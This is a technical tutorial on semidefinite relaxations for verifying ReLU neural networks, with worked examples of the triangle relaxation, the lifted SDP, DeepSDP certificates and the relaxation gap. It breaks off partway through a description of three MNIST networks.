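# Semidefinite programming for neural network verification, and the bilinear matrix inequality that appears when the weights are also optimised

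## What is being proved about a network, and what is a semidefinite program?

Neural network verification means proving mathematical statements about a trained network that hold for every input in a region, whereas testing covers only the inputs tried. Semidefinite programming is one tool for this. It is a form of convex optimisation in which the unknown is a matrix.

The first difficulty in verifying a network is finding a statement precise enough to prove. The lecture notes *Verification of Neural Networks* (Bollig, 2026) point out that nobody can write down exactly which pictures show a dog, and that a neural network would hardly be needed if someone could. Narrower properties can be stated exactly, for example that small changes to a given picture do not change its label, or that a credit decision does not depend on a sensitive attribute.

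### The network and the specification

A feedforward network sends its input x through a sequence of layers. Write x⁰ = x, and let

xᵏ⁺¹ = ReLU(Wᵏxᵏ + bᵏ) for k = 0, 1, …, L−1, and f(x) = Wᴸxᴸ + bᴸ.

The superscripts are layer indices, not powers. Each Wᵏ is a weight matrix and each bᵏ a bias vector, both learned in training. ReLU is the function max(0, z), applied to each neuron separately, and its input z is the neuron's pre-activation. A neuron is active when its output is positive and inactive when its output is zero. If we fix which neurons are active, every layer is a linear map plus a constant, and so is the whole network. The function f is therefore piecewise linear, and each piece is defined on a polyhedron. *When Deep Learning Meets Polyhedral Theory* (Huchette, Muñoz et al., 2025) surveys the field starting from this fact.

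Bollig's notes contain an example small enough to follow by hand. It has two inputs, one hidden layer of three neurons and no biases:

y₁ = max(0, x₁ − x₂), y₂ = max(0, x₂), y₃ = max(0, −x₂), f(x) = y₁ + y₂ − y₃.

Since y₂ − y₃ is just x₂, the network computes max(0, x₁ − x₂) + x₂, which is the larger of x₁ and x₂.

A specification is the statement to be proved. Its most common form is the claim that cᵀf(x) ≤ d for every x in an input region X, where c is a fixed vector and d is a fixed number. The region is usually a box, in which each coordinate may differ by at most ε from a reference input x̂, or a ball, in which the Euclidean distance from x̂ is at most ε. Much of the literature calls the box an ℓ∞ ball, because the ℓ∞ distance is the largest coordinate difference. For a classifier, cᵀf(x) is the score of a wrong class minus the score of the right one. If this difference stays below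 zero throughout X for every wrong class, no perturbation of that size changes the label. In the small example, X could be the box where x₁ and x₂ both lie between −1 and 1, with the claim that the output never exceeds 1.5, which is true because the largest output is 1.

### Why exact answers are expensive

If we fix which neurons in a ReLU network are active, verification becomes a linear program. We can therefore verify the network exactly by solving one linear program for each activation pattern. Each program is easy to solve, but N neurons have up to 2ᴺ patterns.

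Nobody is likely to find a method that is fast on all networks, because deciding whether some input in the region violates the specification is NP-complete. A fast algorithm for this problem would give fast algorithms for thousands of others, for which decades of search have produced none. The claim of NP-completeness goes back to the 2017 work on Reluplex, an early exact verifier. Sälzer and Lange (2021), in *Reachability Is NP-Complete Even for the Simplest Neural Networks*, found gaps in the original proof and repaired them. They showed that the problem is in NP by guessing the activation pattern instead of the input, since nobody had bounded the length of the input's decimal expansion.

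The hardness argument starts from 3-SAT, the problem of making every clause of a logical formula true, where a clause is true if at least one of its three variables or negated variables is true. The network has one input xᵢ between 0 and 1 for each of the n variables. Two ReLUs compute |xᵢ − ½|, which reaches ½ only at 0 and at 1. For each clause, one more ReLU computes max(0, 1 − s), where s adds up xᵢ for every plain variable and 1 − xᵢ for every negated one. The output is the sum of the |xᵢ − ½| terms minus the sum of the clause terms. It can reach n/2 only if every input is exactly 0 or 1 and every clause is true, so proving that the output stays below n/2 amounts to proving that the formula has no solution. Verification is therefore hard even for a network with one hidden layer, one output and a box of inputs.

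Verification remains hard under other restrictions. *Complexity of Deciding Injectivity and Surjectivity of ReLU Neural Networks* (Froese, Grillo and Skutella, 2024) proves that two-layer verification is hard for every input region that contains an open set, whatever its shape. *Iterated Narrow Networks* (Bournez, Cohen and Wurm, 2026) proves that the problem stays NP-complete when no layer has more than four neurons, provided the depth may grow. *Parameterized Hardness of Zonotope Containment and Neural Network Verification* (Froese, Grillo and colleagues, 2025) proves that even approximating the maximum of a ReLU network within any multiplicative factor is NP-hard. So unless P = NP, no polynomial-time bound, semidefinite or otherwise, can be guaranteed to stay within a fixed factor of the true maximum for all ReLU networks.

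A complete verifier always reaches the right answer eventually, but it may take exponential time. A sound but incomplete verifier is fast and never approves a false specification, but it sometimes fails to prove a true one. Semidefinite methods are sound but incomplete.

### Attacks and certificates

An attack searches the region for an input that violates the specification, typically by following the gradient of cᵀf(x) uphill. Finding one proves the specification false, but a failed search doesn't prove it true, because another attack may succeed. This has happened repeatedly. *Semidefinite relaxations for certifying robustness to adversarial examples* (Raghunathan, Steinhardt and Liang, 2018) mentions a published defence that attackers broke within five days, and a single paper that broke seven defences from one conference.

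A certificate is a set of numbers that proves the specification holds and that anyone can check. If the specification fails, a violating input proves it, and anyone can check that input by running the network on it. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) sets out the scoring rules for the annual verification competition. A correct proof or a correct counterexample earns 10 points, "unknown" earns nothing, and a wrong answer loses 150. When two tools disagree, the one that reported a violation must produce the input. Computers round, so even this check can be inexact. Earlier editions accepted counterexamples that missed the constraints by a small tolerance, so in principle two contradictory answers could both count as correct. The 2026 rules require the input to meet its constraints exactly.

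### Positive semidefinite matrices and semidefinite programs

A symmetric matrix M is positive semidefinite (PSD, written M ⪰ 0) if vᵀMv ≥ 0 for every vector v. Since vᵀMv is a quadratic polynomial in the entries of v, the single condition M ⪰ 0 guarantees that a quadratic is nonnegative for every one of infinitely many v, which is the kind of guarantee verification needs.

Take M = [1 t; t 1], with the semicolon separating the rows. Then

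vᵀMv = v₁² + 2t·v₁v₂ + v₂² = (v₁ + t·v₂)² + (1 − t²)·v₂².

This is nonnegative for every v exactly when t lies between −1 and 1. More generally, [a b; b c] is PSD when a ≥ 0, c ≥ 0 and ac ≥ b².

The condition [1 t; t 1] ⪰ 0 is a linear matrix inequality (LMI): a PSD constraint on a matrix whose entries depend on the unknowns only through constants and multiples of single unknowns. Its solutions always form a convex set, because the average of two PSD matrices is PSD. A semidefinite program (SDP) maximises or minimises a linear function under such constraints. In standard form it reads

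maximise ⟨C, X⟩ subject to ⟨Aᵢ, X⟩ = bᵢ for i = 1, …, m, and X ⪰ 0,

where ⟨A, B⟩ means: multiply the two matrices entry by entry and add up. A linear program is the special case in which every matrix is diagonal. "Maximise t subject to [1 t; t 1] ⪰ 0" is a small SDP with answer 1. Under mild conditions, solvers get as close to the optimum as one likes in polynomial time, although the cost climbs steeply with the size of the matrix.

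### Why an unfinished solver can still deliver a proof

Suppose somebody wants to prove an upper bound on t in that small problem without trusting a solver. Here X = [1 t; t 1], and its two diagonal entries must equal 1. Attach a multiplier to each of these two constraints, λ₁ and λ₂, and form the matrix S = [λ₁ −½; −½ λ₂]. Multiplying entry by entry gives

⟨S, X⟩ = λ₁ + λ₂ − t.

If S is PSD, the left side cannot be negative, because any PSD matrix X is a sum of terms vvᵀ, and ⟨S, vvᵀ⟩ = vᵀSv ≥ 0. S is PSD exactly when both multipliers are nonnegative and λ₁λ₂ ≥ ¼, so t ≤ λ₁ + λ₂ for all such multipliers.

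By weak duality, if multipliers λᵢ make λ₁A₁ + … + λₘAₘ − C PSD, then the maximum in the standard form is at most λ₁b₁ + … + λₘbₘ. Such multipliers are called a feasible dual point. Finding the ones that give the smallest bound is the dual problem, which is also an SDP.

The multipliers need not be the best ones. In the example, (1, 1) proves t ≤ 2, (1, ½) proves t ≤ 1.5, and (½, ½) proves t ≤ 1, which is tight. All three are correct proofs. If the specification only requires t ≤ 2, a solver that stops at (1, 1) has done enough. With a relaxation of a network the chain has one more link:

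true worst case ≤ optimum of the relaxation ≤ value of any feasible dual point.

A half-finished run on the original (primal) problem offers nothing comparable. Reaching t = 0.6 shows only that the maximum is at least 0.6.

Rounding matters here too, because a numerical solver may return multipliers for which S is PSD only up to a small error, for example with λ₁λ₂ slightly below ¼. Strictly speaking, such multipliers do not prove a bound. In this example, raising both multipliers by a small δ fixes the problem. It adds δ to the diagonal of S and worsens the bound by 2δ. A careful verifier makes such a correction before reporting a result.

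### The Schur complement

Many useful conditions are quadratic in the unknowns and so do not look like LMIs. The Schur complement turns some of them into LMIs. If C is PSD and invertible, then

[A B; Bᵀ C] ⪰ 0 exactly when A − BC⁻¹Bᵀ ⪰ 0.

In the scalar case, [t x; x 1] ⪰ 0 exactly when t ≥ x², because t·p² + 2x·pq + q² = (q + x·p)² + (t − x²)·p². This replaces a condition that is quadratic in x with an LMI, since the matrix contains t and x only linearly. The reverse inequality, t ≤ x², cannot be written as an LMI, because LMIs describe only convex sets and the region below a parabola is not convex. With matrices, the same rule turns WᵀW ⪯ γ²I (meaning that γ²I − WᵀW is PSD, so that W stretches no vector by more than a factor of γ) into the LMI [γ²I Wᵀ; W I] ⪰ 0, in which W appears linearly.

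### The linear baselines

Semidefinite methods have to compete with cheaper ones built on linear inequalities. Consider one neuron with pre-activation z and output y = max(0, z), and suppose that z is known to lie between l and u. If l ≥ 0 the neuron simply copies z, and if u ≤ 0 its output is 0, so neither case causes trouble. If l < 0 < u, replace the bent graph of the ReLU by the triangle

y ≥ 0, y ≥ z, y ≤ u(z − l)/(u − l).

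*A Convex Relaxation Barrier to Tight Robustness Verification of Neural Networks* (Salman, Yang and colleagues, 2019) traces this triangle relaxation to Ehlers (2017). The triangle is the convex hull of the graph, so no convex relaxation of one neuron on its own can be tighter. Relaxing every neuron this way turns the whole network into a linear program that *The Convex Relaxation Barrier, Revisited* (2020) describes as small and relatively easy to solve in practice.

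In the example network, the pre-activation of y₁ ranges over [−2, 2] and those of y₂ and y₃ over [−1, 1]. The triangles give y₁ ≤ (x₁ − x₂)/2 + 1, y₂ ≤ (x₂ + 1)/2 and y₃ ≥ 0, so

f(x) ≤ x₁/2 + 3/2 ≤ 2.

The true maximum is 1, and no other choice of inequalities from the triangles brings the bound below 2. At x₁ = x₂ = 1 the triangles allow y₁ = 1, but the real neuron outputs 0. The relaxation gap is 1, so this relaxation cannot prove the true claim that the output never exceeds 1.5.

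Bound propagation computes such bounds without a linear programming solver. It keeps one linear upper bound and one linear lower bound per neuron and substitutes these backwards from the output, layer by layer, choosing the upper or lower line according to the sign of each coefficient. The result is a linear function of the input, and its maximum over a box or ball has a closed formula. The calculation above uses this method. The choice of lines affects the bound. An earlier algorithm, Fast-Lin, gives both lines the same slope, which yields 2.5 instead of 2 on the example. *Efficient Neural Network Robustness Certification with General Activation Functions* (Zhang, Weng and colleagues, 2018) introduced CROWN, which lets the two slopes differ. CROWN bounded a network of over 10,000 neurons in about a minute on one processor core, whereas Reluplex could take several hours to give an exact answer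 for 300 neurons.

Salman and colleagues used more than 22 CPU-years to solve the best possible layer-by-layer relaxation exactly, on networks for the image datasets MNIST and CIFAR-10. The exact solution improved only slightly on an existing fast method. The smallest perturbation that an attack could find was still 1.5 to 5 times larger than the perturbation that the fast method could certify. Some of that gap may be due to weakness in the attack, but better solvers for the same relaxation are unlikely to close it.

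One way past this barrier is to split the problem into cases. In the example, if x₁ ≤ x₂, then y₁ = 0 and the triangles give a bound of 1. Otherwise they give 1.5, which is already enough to prove the claim, and splitting this second case on the sign of x₂ lowers its bound to 1. This strategy is called branch and bound. Combined with fast bound propagation, it is the core of α,β-CROWN, which won the 2026 competition. The weakness of branch and bound is that the number of cases can double with every neuron split.

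The other way is to relax neurons jointly, since the triangle relaxation is already optimal for a single neuron. Semidefinite programs do this by giving the products of neuron outputs their own entries in a matrix.

All of these methods perform analysis, in which the weights are fixed and only the proof is unknown. In synthesis the weights are also unknown. The constraint then contains products of the weights and the proof's multipliers, so it becomes a bilinear matrix inequality, which is in general not convex.

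## How is a ReLU network turned into a semidefinite program?

The constraints of a semidefinite program must be linear in the entries of a PSD matrix, and max(0, x) is not linear. Raghunathan and colleagues therefore rewrite the ReLU as a few linear and quadratic conditions, then treat every product of two variables as a new variable.

### Three conditions instead of a maximum

From here on, z stands for the output of a neuron, and its pre-activation is x or, in a layer, a = Wx + b. The statement z = max(0, x) holds exactly when

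z ≥ 0, z ≥ x and z(z − x) = 0.

The equation allows only z = 0 or z = x, and the two inequalities require z to be the larger of these, so the three constraints are exactly equivalent to z = max(0, x).

The input region also becomes quadratic. A coordinate xⱼ lies between lⱼ and uⱼ exactly when (xⱼ − lⱼ)(xⱼ − uⱼ) ≤ 0, which multiplies out to

xⱼ² ≤ (lⱼ + uⱼ)xⱼ − lⱼuⱼ.

A box needs one such inequality per coordinate, while a ball of radius ε around x̂ needs only the single inequality ‖x‖² − 2x̂ᵀx + ‖x̂‖² ≤ ε².

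For a network with one hidden layer, verification now means maximising cᵀz subject to these conditions, where c contains the weights from the hidden neurons to the score. The problem is as hard as before, but all of the difficulty comes from products of variables.

### The lifted matrix and its rank

Put a 1, the inputs and the neuron outputs into one vector v = (1, x, z), and form the matrix P = vvᵀ. For a single neuron this is

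P = [1 x z; x x² xz; z xz z²].

Write P[xz] for the entry in row x and column z, and P[x] for the entry in row 1 and column x. Every condition above is linear in these entries:

- P[z] ≥ 0, P[z] ≥ P[x] and P[zz] = P[xz] for the ReLU,
- P[xx] ≤ (l + u)P[x] − lu for the input,
- P[11] = 1.

The objective is also linear in P. The remaining requirement is that P has the form vvᵀ. A matrix with a 1 in its top left corner has this form exactly when it is PSD and has rank one (all its columns are multiples of a single column).

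The rank-one condition is not convex. Take two genuine runs of the neuron, x = −1 with z = 0 and x = 1 with z = 1. Each gives a rank-one matrix, but their average is

[1 0 ½; 0 1 ½; ½ ½ ½],

which has rank two. Raghunathan and colleagues therefore keep P ⪰ 0 and drop the rank condition. Every genuine run still gives a feasible P, so the optimum of the resulting SDP is an upper bound on the true maximum. If the optimal P happens to have rank one, its first column is a genuine run that reaches the bound, and the relaxation is tight.

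By the Schur complement, any PSD matrix P with a 1 in its corner, whatever its rank, lists the averages of some random vector, so P[x] is the average of x, P[xz] is the average of xz, and so on. The relaxation therefore replaces a single run of the network with a mixture of hypothetical runs, and it enforces the ReLU conditions only on average over the mixture. Brown, Schmerling and colleagues (2022) trace the relaxation gap to this averaging in *A Unified View of SDP-based Neural Network Verification through Completely Positive Programming*. They split P into a sum of rank-one terms and show that z(z − x) can add up to zero over the terms without being zero in any of them.

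### One neuron on its own

Averages make the relaxation easy to solve by hand in small cases. Write E[·] for the average over the mixture. Since E[z²] = E[xz],

E[(2z − x)²] = 4E[z²] − 4E[xz] + E[x²] = E[x²].

For a genuine ReLU this is obvious, because 2z − x is then |x|. The square of an average never exceeds the average of the square, and P ⪰ 0 guarantees precisely this for every linear combination of the variables. So (2E[z] − E[x])² ≤ E[x²]. Inserting the input constraint gives

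E[z] ≤ ½(E[x] + √((l + u)E[x] − lu)).

For this neuron, with x in [−1, 1], the SDP is no tighter than the triangle relaxation. The square root is 1, so the SDP's upper boundary is (1 + x)/2, which equals the triangle's upper line u(x − l)/(u − l). The semidefinite bound cannot be lower, because every point on this line is a weighted average of the neuron's input-output pairs at x = −1 and x = 1.

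The SDP is looser than the triangle unless l = −u, when their boundaries agree. If x lies in [−1, 3], for example, the triangle allows z up to 0.75 at x = 0, whereas the SDP allows √3/2 ≈ 0.87. Raghunathan and colleagues also observe that the linear relaxation is tighter for a single neuron. This must be true because the triangle is already the convex hull.

The input constraints have to be quadratic because the linear version, l ≤ P[x] ≤ u, would limit the average of x but not the average of x². A mixture could then contain arbitrarily large positive and negative inputs that cancel, so E[z] would have no upper bound.

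### Two neurons together

Raghunathan and colleagues use a network with two inputs and two hidden neurons to show where the SDP does better:

z₁ = max(0, x₁ + x₂), z₂ = max(0, x₁ − x₂), maximise z₁ + z₂ for x₁ and x₂ in [−1, 1].

Depending on which neurons are active, the sum equals 0, x₁ + x₂, x₁ − x₂ or 2x₁. None of these exceeds 2, and x₁ = 1 with x₂ = 0 reaches 2.

Both pre-activations range over [−2, 2], so the triangles give z₁ ≤ (x₁ + x₂)/2 + 1 and z₂ ≤ (x₁ − x₂)/2 + 1. Adding these yields z₁ + z₂ ≤ x₁ + 2 ≤ 3. The triangles allow z₁ + z₂ = 3 at x₁ = 1 and x₂ = 0, where both outputs are 1.5.

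For the SDP, apply the inequality from the single neuron to each pre-activation, a₁ = x₁ + x₂ and a₂ = x₁ − x₂, and add the results:

(2E[z₁] − E[a₁])² + (2E[z₂] − E[a₂])² ≤ E[a₁²] + E[a₂²] = 2E[x₁²] + 2E[x₂²] ≤ 4.

Two numbers whose squares add up to at most 4 have a sum of at most 2√2. Since a₁ + a₂ = 2x₁, this gives 2E[z₁ + z₂] − 2E[x₁] ≤ 2√2, and therefore

E[z₁ + z₂] ≤ E[x₁] + √2 ≤ 1 + √2 ≈ 2.41.

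An equal mixture of two hypothetical runs reaches this value:

| Input (x₁, x₂) | Hypothetical outputs (z₁, z₂) | Real outputs |
|---|---|---|
| (1, 1) | (1.71, 0.71) | (2, 0) |
| (1, −1) | (0.71, 1.71) | (0, 2) |

The exact values are 1 + 1/√2 and 1/√2. Neither row satisfies the ReLU equation z(z − a) = 0, because z(z − a) is −½ for one neuron and +½ for the other. For each neuron, however, the average of z(z − a) over the two rows is zero. The resulting P has rank two and satisfies every constraint of the SDP, so 1 + √2 is the SDP's exact optimum.

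The improvement from 3 to 2.41 comes entirely from the line that gives the two neurons a shared limit. E[a₁²] and E[a₂²] can each be as large as 4, and if both were 4 at once, the same calculation would give x₁ + 2, the triangle bound. But x₁ + x₂ can only be ±2 when x₁ − x₂ is 0, so the two pre-activations cannot both be large. The matrix P enforces this because both pre-activations are combinations of the same two inputs, so their second moments come from the same entries. The triangles treat each neuron separately, so for a fixed input such as x₁ = x₂ = ½ they allow any pair of outputs from a rectangle, while the SDP allows only part of it. For networks with random weights, the SDP's advantage grows with the number of inputs and neurons.

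### More layers

With several hidden layers, v contains the input and the activations of every layer, v = (1, x⁰, x¹, …, xᴸ). Each neuron contributes its three conditions, which relate products within its own layer to products with the layer before. P also contains products of neurons in non-adjacent layers. Those entries appear in no ReLU condition, but P ⪰ 0 still constrains them together with the other entries.

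The largest network that Raghunathan and colleagues certified this way takes 784-pixel images as input and has hidden layers of 200, 100 and 50 neurons. The matrix P for this network has 1,135 rows and about 645,000 distinct entries.

Deeper networks need extra constraints. In the relaxation, a neuron's output can differ from its true value by an amount that depends on the average square of its pre-activation, and in deeper layers the input box limits that square only indirectly. Raghunathan and colleagues therefore compute crude bounds for every hidden neuron by interval arithmetic, which takes the worst case of each weighted term separately. If a neuron's output lies between 0 and u, they add the constraint E[z²] ≤ uE[z]. Without these constraints, more than 90% of their test images stayed uncertified.

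### Writing the proof down directly: DeepSDP

*Safety Verification and Robustness Analysis of Neural Networks via Quadratic Constraints* (Fazlyab, Morari and Pappas, 2019) takes the opposite approach. The unknowns of its program, DeepSDP, are the numbers that make up a proof.

DeepSDP takes its method from robust control, where engineers describe a nonlinear or uncertain component by quadratic constraints, which are quadratic inequalities that the component's inputs and outputs always satisfy. It replaces the network's activation functions with constraints of this kind. Any property that holds for all values satisfying the constraints also holds for the network.

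The S-procedure turns this into a search over multipliers. Suppose the quadratics q₁, …, qₘ are nonnegative on every genuine run, and the aim is to prove that another quadratic q₀ is never positive. It is enough to find multipliers τᵢ ≥ 0 such that

q₀(v) + τ₁q₁(v) + … + τₘqₘ(v) ≤ 0 for every vector v of the form (1, x, z), whether or not v comes from a run.

On an actual run of the network the added terms are nonnegative, so q₀ must be at most zero there. The condition requires a certain symmetric matrix to be negative semidefinite. Because the weights are fixed, this matrix depends linearly on the multipliers, and the condition is an LMI. The specification may still be true even if no suitable multipliers exist.

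For one hidden layer and a box, with aᵢ for the pre-activation of neuron i, the condition reads

cᵀz − d + Σⱼ γⱼ(xⱼ − lⱼ)(uⱼ − xⱼ) + Σᵢ [λᵢzᵢ(aᵢ − zᵢ) + νᵢ(zᵢ − aᵢ) + ηᵢzᵢ] ≤ 0 for all x and z.

Each multiplier belongs to one fact about the network:

| Fact | Multiplier | Sign |
|---|---|---|
| zᵢ(aᵢ − zᵢ) = 0 | λᵢ | any |
| zᵢ ≥ aᵢ | νᵢ | ≥ 0 |
| zᵢ ≥ 0 | ηᵢ | ≥ 0 |
| lⱼ ≤ xⱼ ≤ uⱼ | γⱼ | ≥ 0 |

When the input set is a ball, a single term μ(ε² − ‖x − x̂‖²) with μ ≥ 0 replaces the sum over γⱼ. The bound d also enters linearly, so DeepSDP can minimise it to find the best bound that this kind of proof can give. Repeating the calculation for several directions c encloses all possible outputs in a polygon, or a polytope in higher dimensions. A variant of the program finds a small ellipsoid that contains the outputs.

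In the single-neuron example, the claim z ≤ (1 + x)/2 has a proof with λ = 1 and γ = ¼:

z − x/2 − ½ + ¼(1 − x²) + z(x − z) = −¼(1 + x − 2z)².

The right side is never positive. On a genuine run, the two added terms on the left are nonnegative, and the claim follows.

For the two-neuron example, take λ₁ = λ₂ = 1/√2, γ₁ = (2 + √2)/4, γ₂ = √2/4, and set all νᵢ and ηᵢ to zero. With d = 1 + √2, the left side of the condition then equals

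−½(x₁ − 1)² − (1/√2)(z₁ − a₁/2 − 1/√2)² − (1/√2)(z₂ − a₂/2 − 1/√2)².

Anyone can confirm this by multiplying out, so the six multipliers for the neurons and the two for the box are a complete certificate. With the rounded values λ₁ = λ₂ = 0.7, γ₁ = 0.85 and γ₂ = 0.35, the proven bound is 2.4143, compared with the optimal 2.4142.

The multipliers ν and η matter when a neuron lowers the score, because the proof then requires a lower bound on the neuron's output. For instance, if z = max(0, x), then x − z ≤ 0 follows from ν = 1 alone, since x − z + (z − x) = 0.

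### Why the two programs are duals

The long expression in the S-procedure is a quadratic in v, so it equals vᵀMv = ⟨M, vvᵀ⟩ for some symmetric matrix M. If vvᵀ is replaced by any feasible P of the lifted program, the terms with multipliers stay nonnegative, because the constraints on P require it. If −M is PSD, then ⟨M, P⟩ ≤ 0, so the lifted objective is at most d, which is weak duality. Each multiplier of DeepSDP is the dual variable of one linear constraint on P, and the LMI is the dual counterpart of P ⪰ 0. *Tight Semidefinite Relaxations for Verifying Robustness of Neural Networks* (2025) derives DeepSDP this way, by lifting the quadratic problem with all of DeepSDP's constraints and taking the dual.

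When both problems use the same constraints, their optimal values are equal. Semidefinite duality guarantees this whenever some choice of multipliers makes −M strictly positive definite. For one hidden layer and a box of inputs, such a choice always exists, because we can make every λᵢ positive and then make the γⱼ and d large enough. In the two-neuron example, the mixture of two runs reaches 1 + √2, and the certificate proves that nothing exceeds it.

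### Activation functions other than ReLU

The equation z(z − x) = 0 is special to ReLU. For other activation functions φ, Fazlyab and colleagues use the slope restriction. If the slope of φ between any two points lies in [α, β], then for all x and x′

(φ(x) − φ(x′) − α(x − x′)) · (φ(x) − φ(x′) − β(x − x′)) ≤ 0.

ReLU, sigmoid and tanh all satisfy this with α = 0 and β = 1. For tanh, setting x′ = 0 gives z(z − x) ≤ 0. This resembles the ReLU condition but is an inequality, so its multiplier λ must be nonnegative. It is also much weaker, because it allows any z between 0 and x.

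Fazlyab and colleagues use a narrower sector when the range of the pre-activation x is known. If x lies in [−1, 1], for example, tanh(x) lies between 0.76x and x. They can also intersect several sectors anchored at different points of the curve. In *Certifying Incremental Quadratic Constraints for Neural Networks via Convex Optimization*, Hashemi, Ruths and Fazlyab (2020) instead use the smallest and largest slopes on the interval, which are 0.42 and 1 for tanh on [−1, 1]. Their constraints apply to the difference between two runs of the network, which is the form needed to bound the Lipschitz constant.

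### Where the constraint sets differ

Both programs contain the three ReLU conditions, but the originally published versions differ in their other constraints, so for deeper networks one is not exactly the dual of the other. Brown and colleagues rewrite both in a common notation and compare them constraint by constraint.

The program of Raghunathan and colleagues includes the quadratic bounds E[z²] ≤ uE[z] on hidden neurons. DeepSDP instead uses interval bounds to find neurons that are active, or inactive, on the whole input region. For an always-active neuron, z ≥ a becomes an equation, so ν may take either sign. For an always-inactive neuron, z ≥ 0 becomes an equation, so η may take either sign. DeepSDP can also include the quadratic bounds, since Fazlyab and colleagues give a quadratic constraint for any activation function with bounded values.

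DeepSDP in turn has constraints on pairs of neurons. All neurons apply the same function φ, so the slope restriction also holds between the pre-activations of two different neurons i and j, even in different layers:

(zᵢ − zⱼ)(zᵢ − zⱼ − (aᵢ − aⱼ)) ≤ 0.

Let sᵢ = zᵢ − aᵢ, the amount by which the ReLU raises its input. Because zᵢsᵢ = 0 and zⱼsⱼ = 0, the pair constraint reduces to zᵢsⱼ + zⱼsᵢ ≥ 0. Brown and colleagues split this into two constraints, zᵢsⱼ ≥ 0 and zⱼsᵢ ≥ 0. The split changes nothing for actual runs of the network, because all four factors are nonnegative. It does matter in the lifted program, where the averages of the two products can have a nonnegative sum while one of them is negative. The program that Brown and colleagues present as equivalent to DeepSDP can therefore be tighter than DeepSDP.

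A network with n neurons has n(n − 1)/2 pairs of neurons, which is 61,075 for the 350 hidden neurons of the image network above. Fazlyab and colleagues found most of the pair constraints redundant, but had no way to tell in advance which ones matter. In their experiments, constraints on pairs across layers tightened the bounds considerably, while those on pairs within one layer made no difference. On random networks, DeepSDP also gave somewhat tighter bounds than Raghunathan and colleagues' program, mainly on the deeper networks.

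Constraints on pairs of neurons in the same layer can tighten the bound, however. For example, a three-neuron network computes max(x₁, x₂) on the box [−1, 1]². The true maximum is 1, and the triangles give 2. The lifted program with only the three ReLU conditions and the box gives ½ + 3√3/4 ≈ 1.80. Every optimal P of that program violates the pair constraint between y₁ = max(0, x₁ − x₂) and y₃ = max(0, −x₂), so DeepSDP, which includes this constraint, gives a strictly lower bound. Its bound cannot fall below 1.56, because a matrix with that value satisfies all the pair constraints. Neither program can therefore prove that the output stays below 1.5, which the triangles can prove after one case split.

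## How much is lost in the relaxation, and why?

The three-neuron network from the previous section has a true maximum of 1, but the best upper bound DeepSDP can give is 1.56. The loss comes from dropping the rank condition, which allows a mixture of hypothetical runs in place of a single run. The size of the loss depends on how far the runs in the mixture can spread.

### Vectors in place of numbers

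Any PSD matrix P can be written as VVᵀ, so each entry of P is the dot product of two rows of V. Raghunathan and colleagues use this to represent the input x, the pre-activation a and the output z as vectors, and the constant 1 as a unit vector e. The dot product x·e is then the average E[x], x·z is E[xz], and |x|² is E[x²]. For a mixture of k equally likely runs, each variable's vector lists its values in the k runs, divided by √k.

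In a genuine run every vector is a number times e, so all of them lie on one line. Without the rank condition they may point in any direction, and the constraints turn into geometry:

- The input bound l ≤ x ≤ u puts x in a ball around ½(l + u)e with radius ½(u − l).
- The equation z(z − a) = 0 makes z perpendicular to z − a. By Thales' theorem, z then lies on the sphere that has the segment from 0 to a as its diameter.
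- The inequalities z ≥ 0 and z ≥ a require z to reach at least as far in the direction of e as both 0 and a do.

The centre of the sphere is a/2 and its radius is ½|a|, so z can reach ½(a·e + |a|) in the direction of e. The real neuron would output max(0, a·e). The difference between these two values is the most that one neuron can overshoot:

½(|a| − |a·e|).

The overshoot is zero if a is parallel to e, and it grows as a tilts away. For a given a·e it depends only on the length of a, so constraints that keep E[a²] small tighten the bound. In the two-neuron example, the optimal x₁ equals e and the optimal x₂ is a unit vector perpendicular to it. Both pre-activation vectors have length √2 and make an angle of 45° with e. Each neuron overshoots by (√2 − 1)/2 ≈ 0.21, and together the two overshoots account for the whole gap between 2 and 2.41.

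The input region limits how far the vectors can tilt away from e. If an input vector has component t along e, the ball constraint limits the squared length of its perpendicular part to (u − t)(t − l). This limit is largest when t is in the middle of the interval and zero at the ends. The perpendicular part of every pre-activation is a combination of the inputs' perpendicular parts, so the same limits jointly constrain the tilt of all the neurons.

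### The square root of the dimension

Raghunathan and colleagues prove that, for random networks, the difference this sharing makes grows with the size of the network. Their network has d inputs between −1 and 1, one hidden layer of m neurons and no biases. Each weight is +1 or −1 with equal probability, and the output is the sum of the hidden neurons.

Each pre-activation ranges from −d to d, so at the input x = 0 the triangle relaxation allows every neuron to output d/2. The linear bound is therefore at least md/2.

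For the SDP, the proof comes down to three steps when written with averages:

1. The ReLU equation gives E[zᵢ²] = E[zᵢaᵢ] for each neuron. Adding these up gives E[‖z‖²] = E[zᵀWx].
2. Let ‖W‖ be the largest factor by which W stretches a vector. The right side is then at most ‖W‖ · √E[‖x‖²] · √E[‖z‖²], and E[‖x‖²] ≤ d because of the box. Dividing by √E[‖z‖²] leaves √E[‖z‖²] ≤ ‖W‖√d.
3. The sum of the m average outputs is at most √m times the length of the vector E[z], so the bound is at most √m · √d · ‖W‖.

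If the entries of W are random signs, ‖W‖ is at most a constant times √m + √d, except with a probability that shrinks exponentially in m + d. The semidefinite bound is then at most a constant times m√d + d√m, and the ratio of the linear bound to the semidefinite bound grows like the square root of the smaller of m and d. When m and d are large, ‖W‖ is close to √m + √d, so with 10,000 inputs and 10,000 neurons the linear bound is at least 25 times the semidefinite one.

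The theorem compares only two upper bounds, but a short calculation shows that the true maximum grows as fast as the semidefinite bound. For any corner x of the box, the outputs at x and −x add up to the sum of all |aᵢ|, which is typically about 0.8m√d, so one of them is at least about 0.4m√d. The corner where each input has the same sign as the sum of its weights gives an output of at least about 0.8d√m. On these networks, the SDP bound is therefore at most a constant factor above the true maximum, while the triangle bound exceeds it by a factor that grows with the dimension.

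The assumptions favour the SDP. The weights are random rather than trained, all output weights are positive, and the box is so large that every neuron can switch between active and inactive. In a small region around an image, many neurons never switch, and the triangle relaxation is exact for those.

A square root of the dimension also appears when the input region is a ball. Consider a linear lower bound on −max(0, x₁) − max(0, x₂) over the disc of radius 1. Bound propagation encloses the disc in a square and obtains −½(x₁ + x₂) − 1. On the disc itself, the constant can be raised to −0.71. For a single ReLU layer and a ball of any dimension n centred at zero, *SDP-CROWN* (2025) proves that a semidefinite relaxation finds the best constant exactly. It also proves that this improves on bound propagation by at most a factor of √n, which is the factor in this example.

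### Three networks from 2018

Raghunathan and colleagues also tested the relaxation on three trained networks for MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits. None of the training procedures used the new SDP:

- The gradient-trained network has one hidden layer of 500 neurons. Its training penalised a bound on the network's gradient, which came from an earlier and different SDP.
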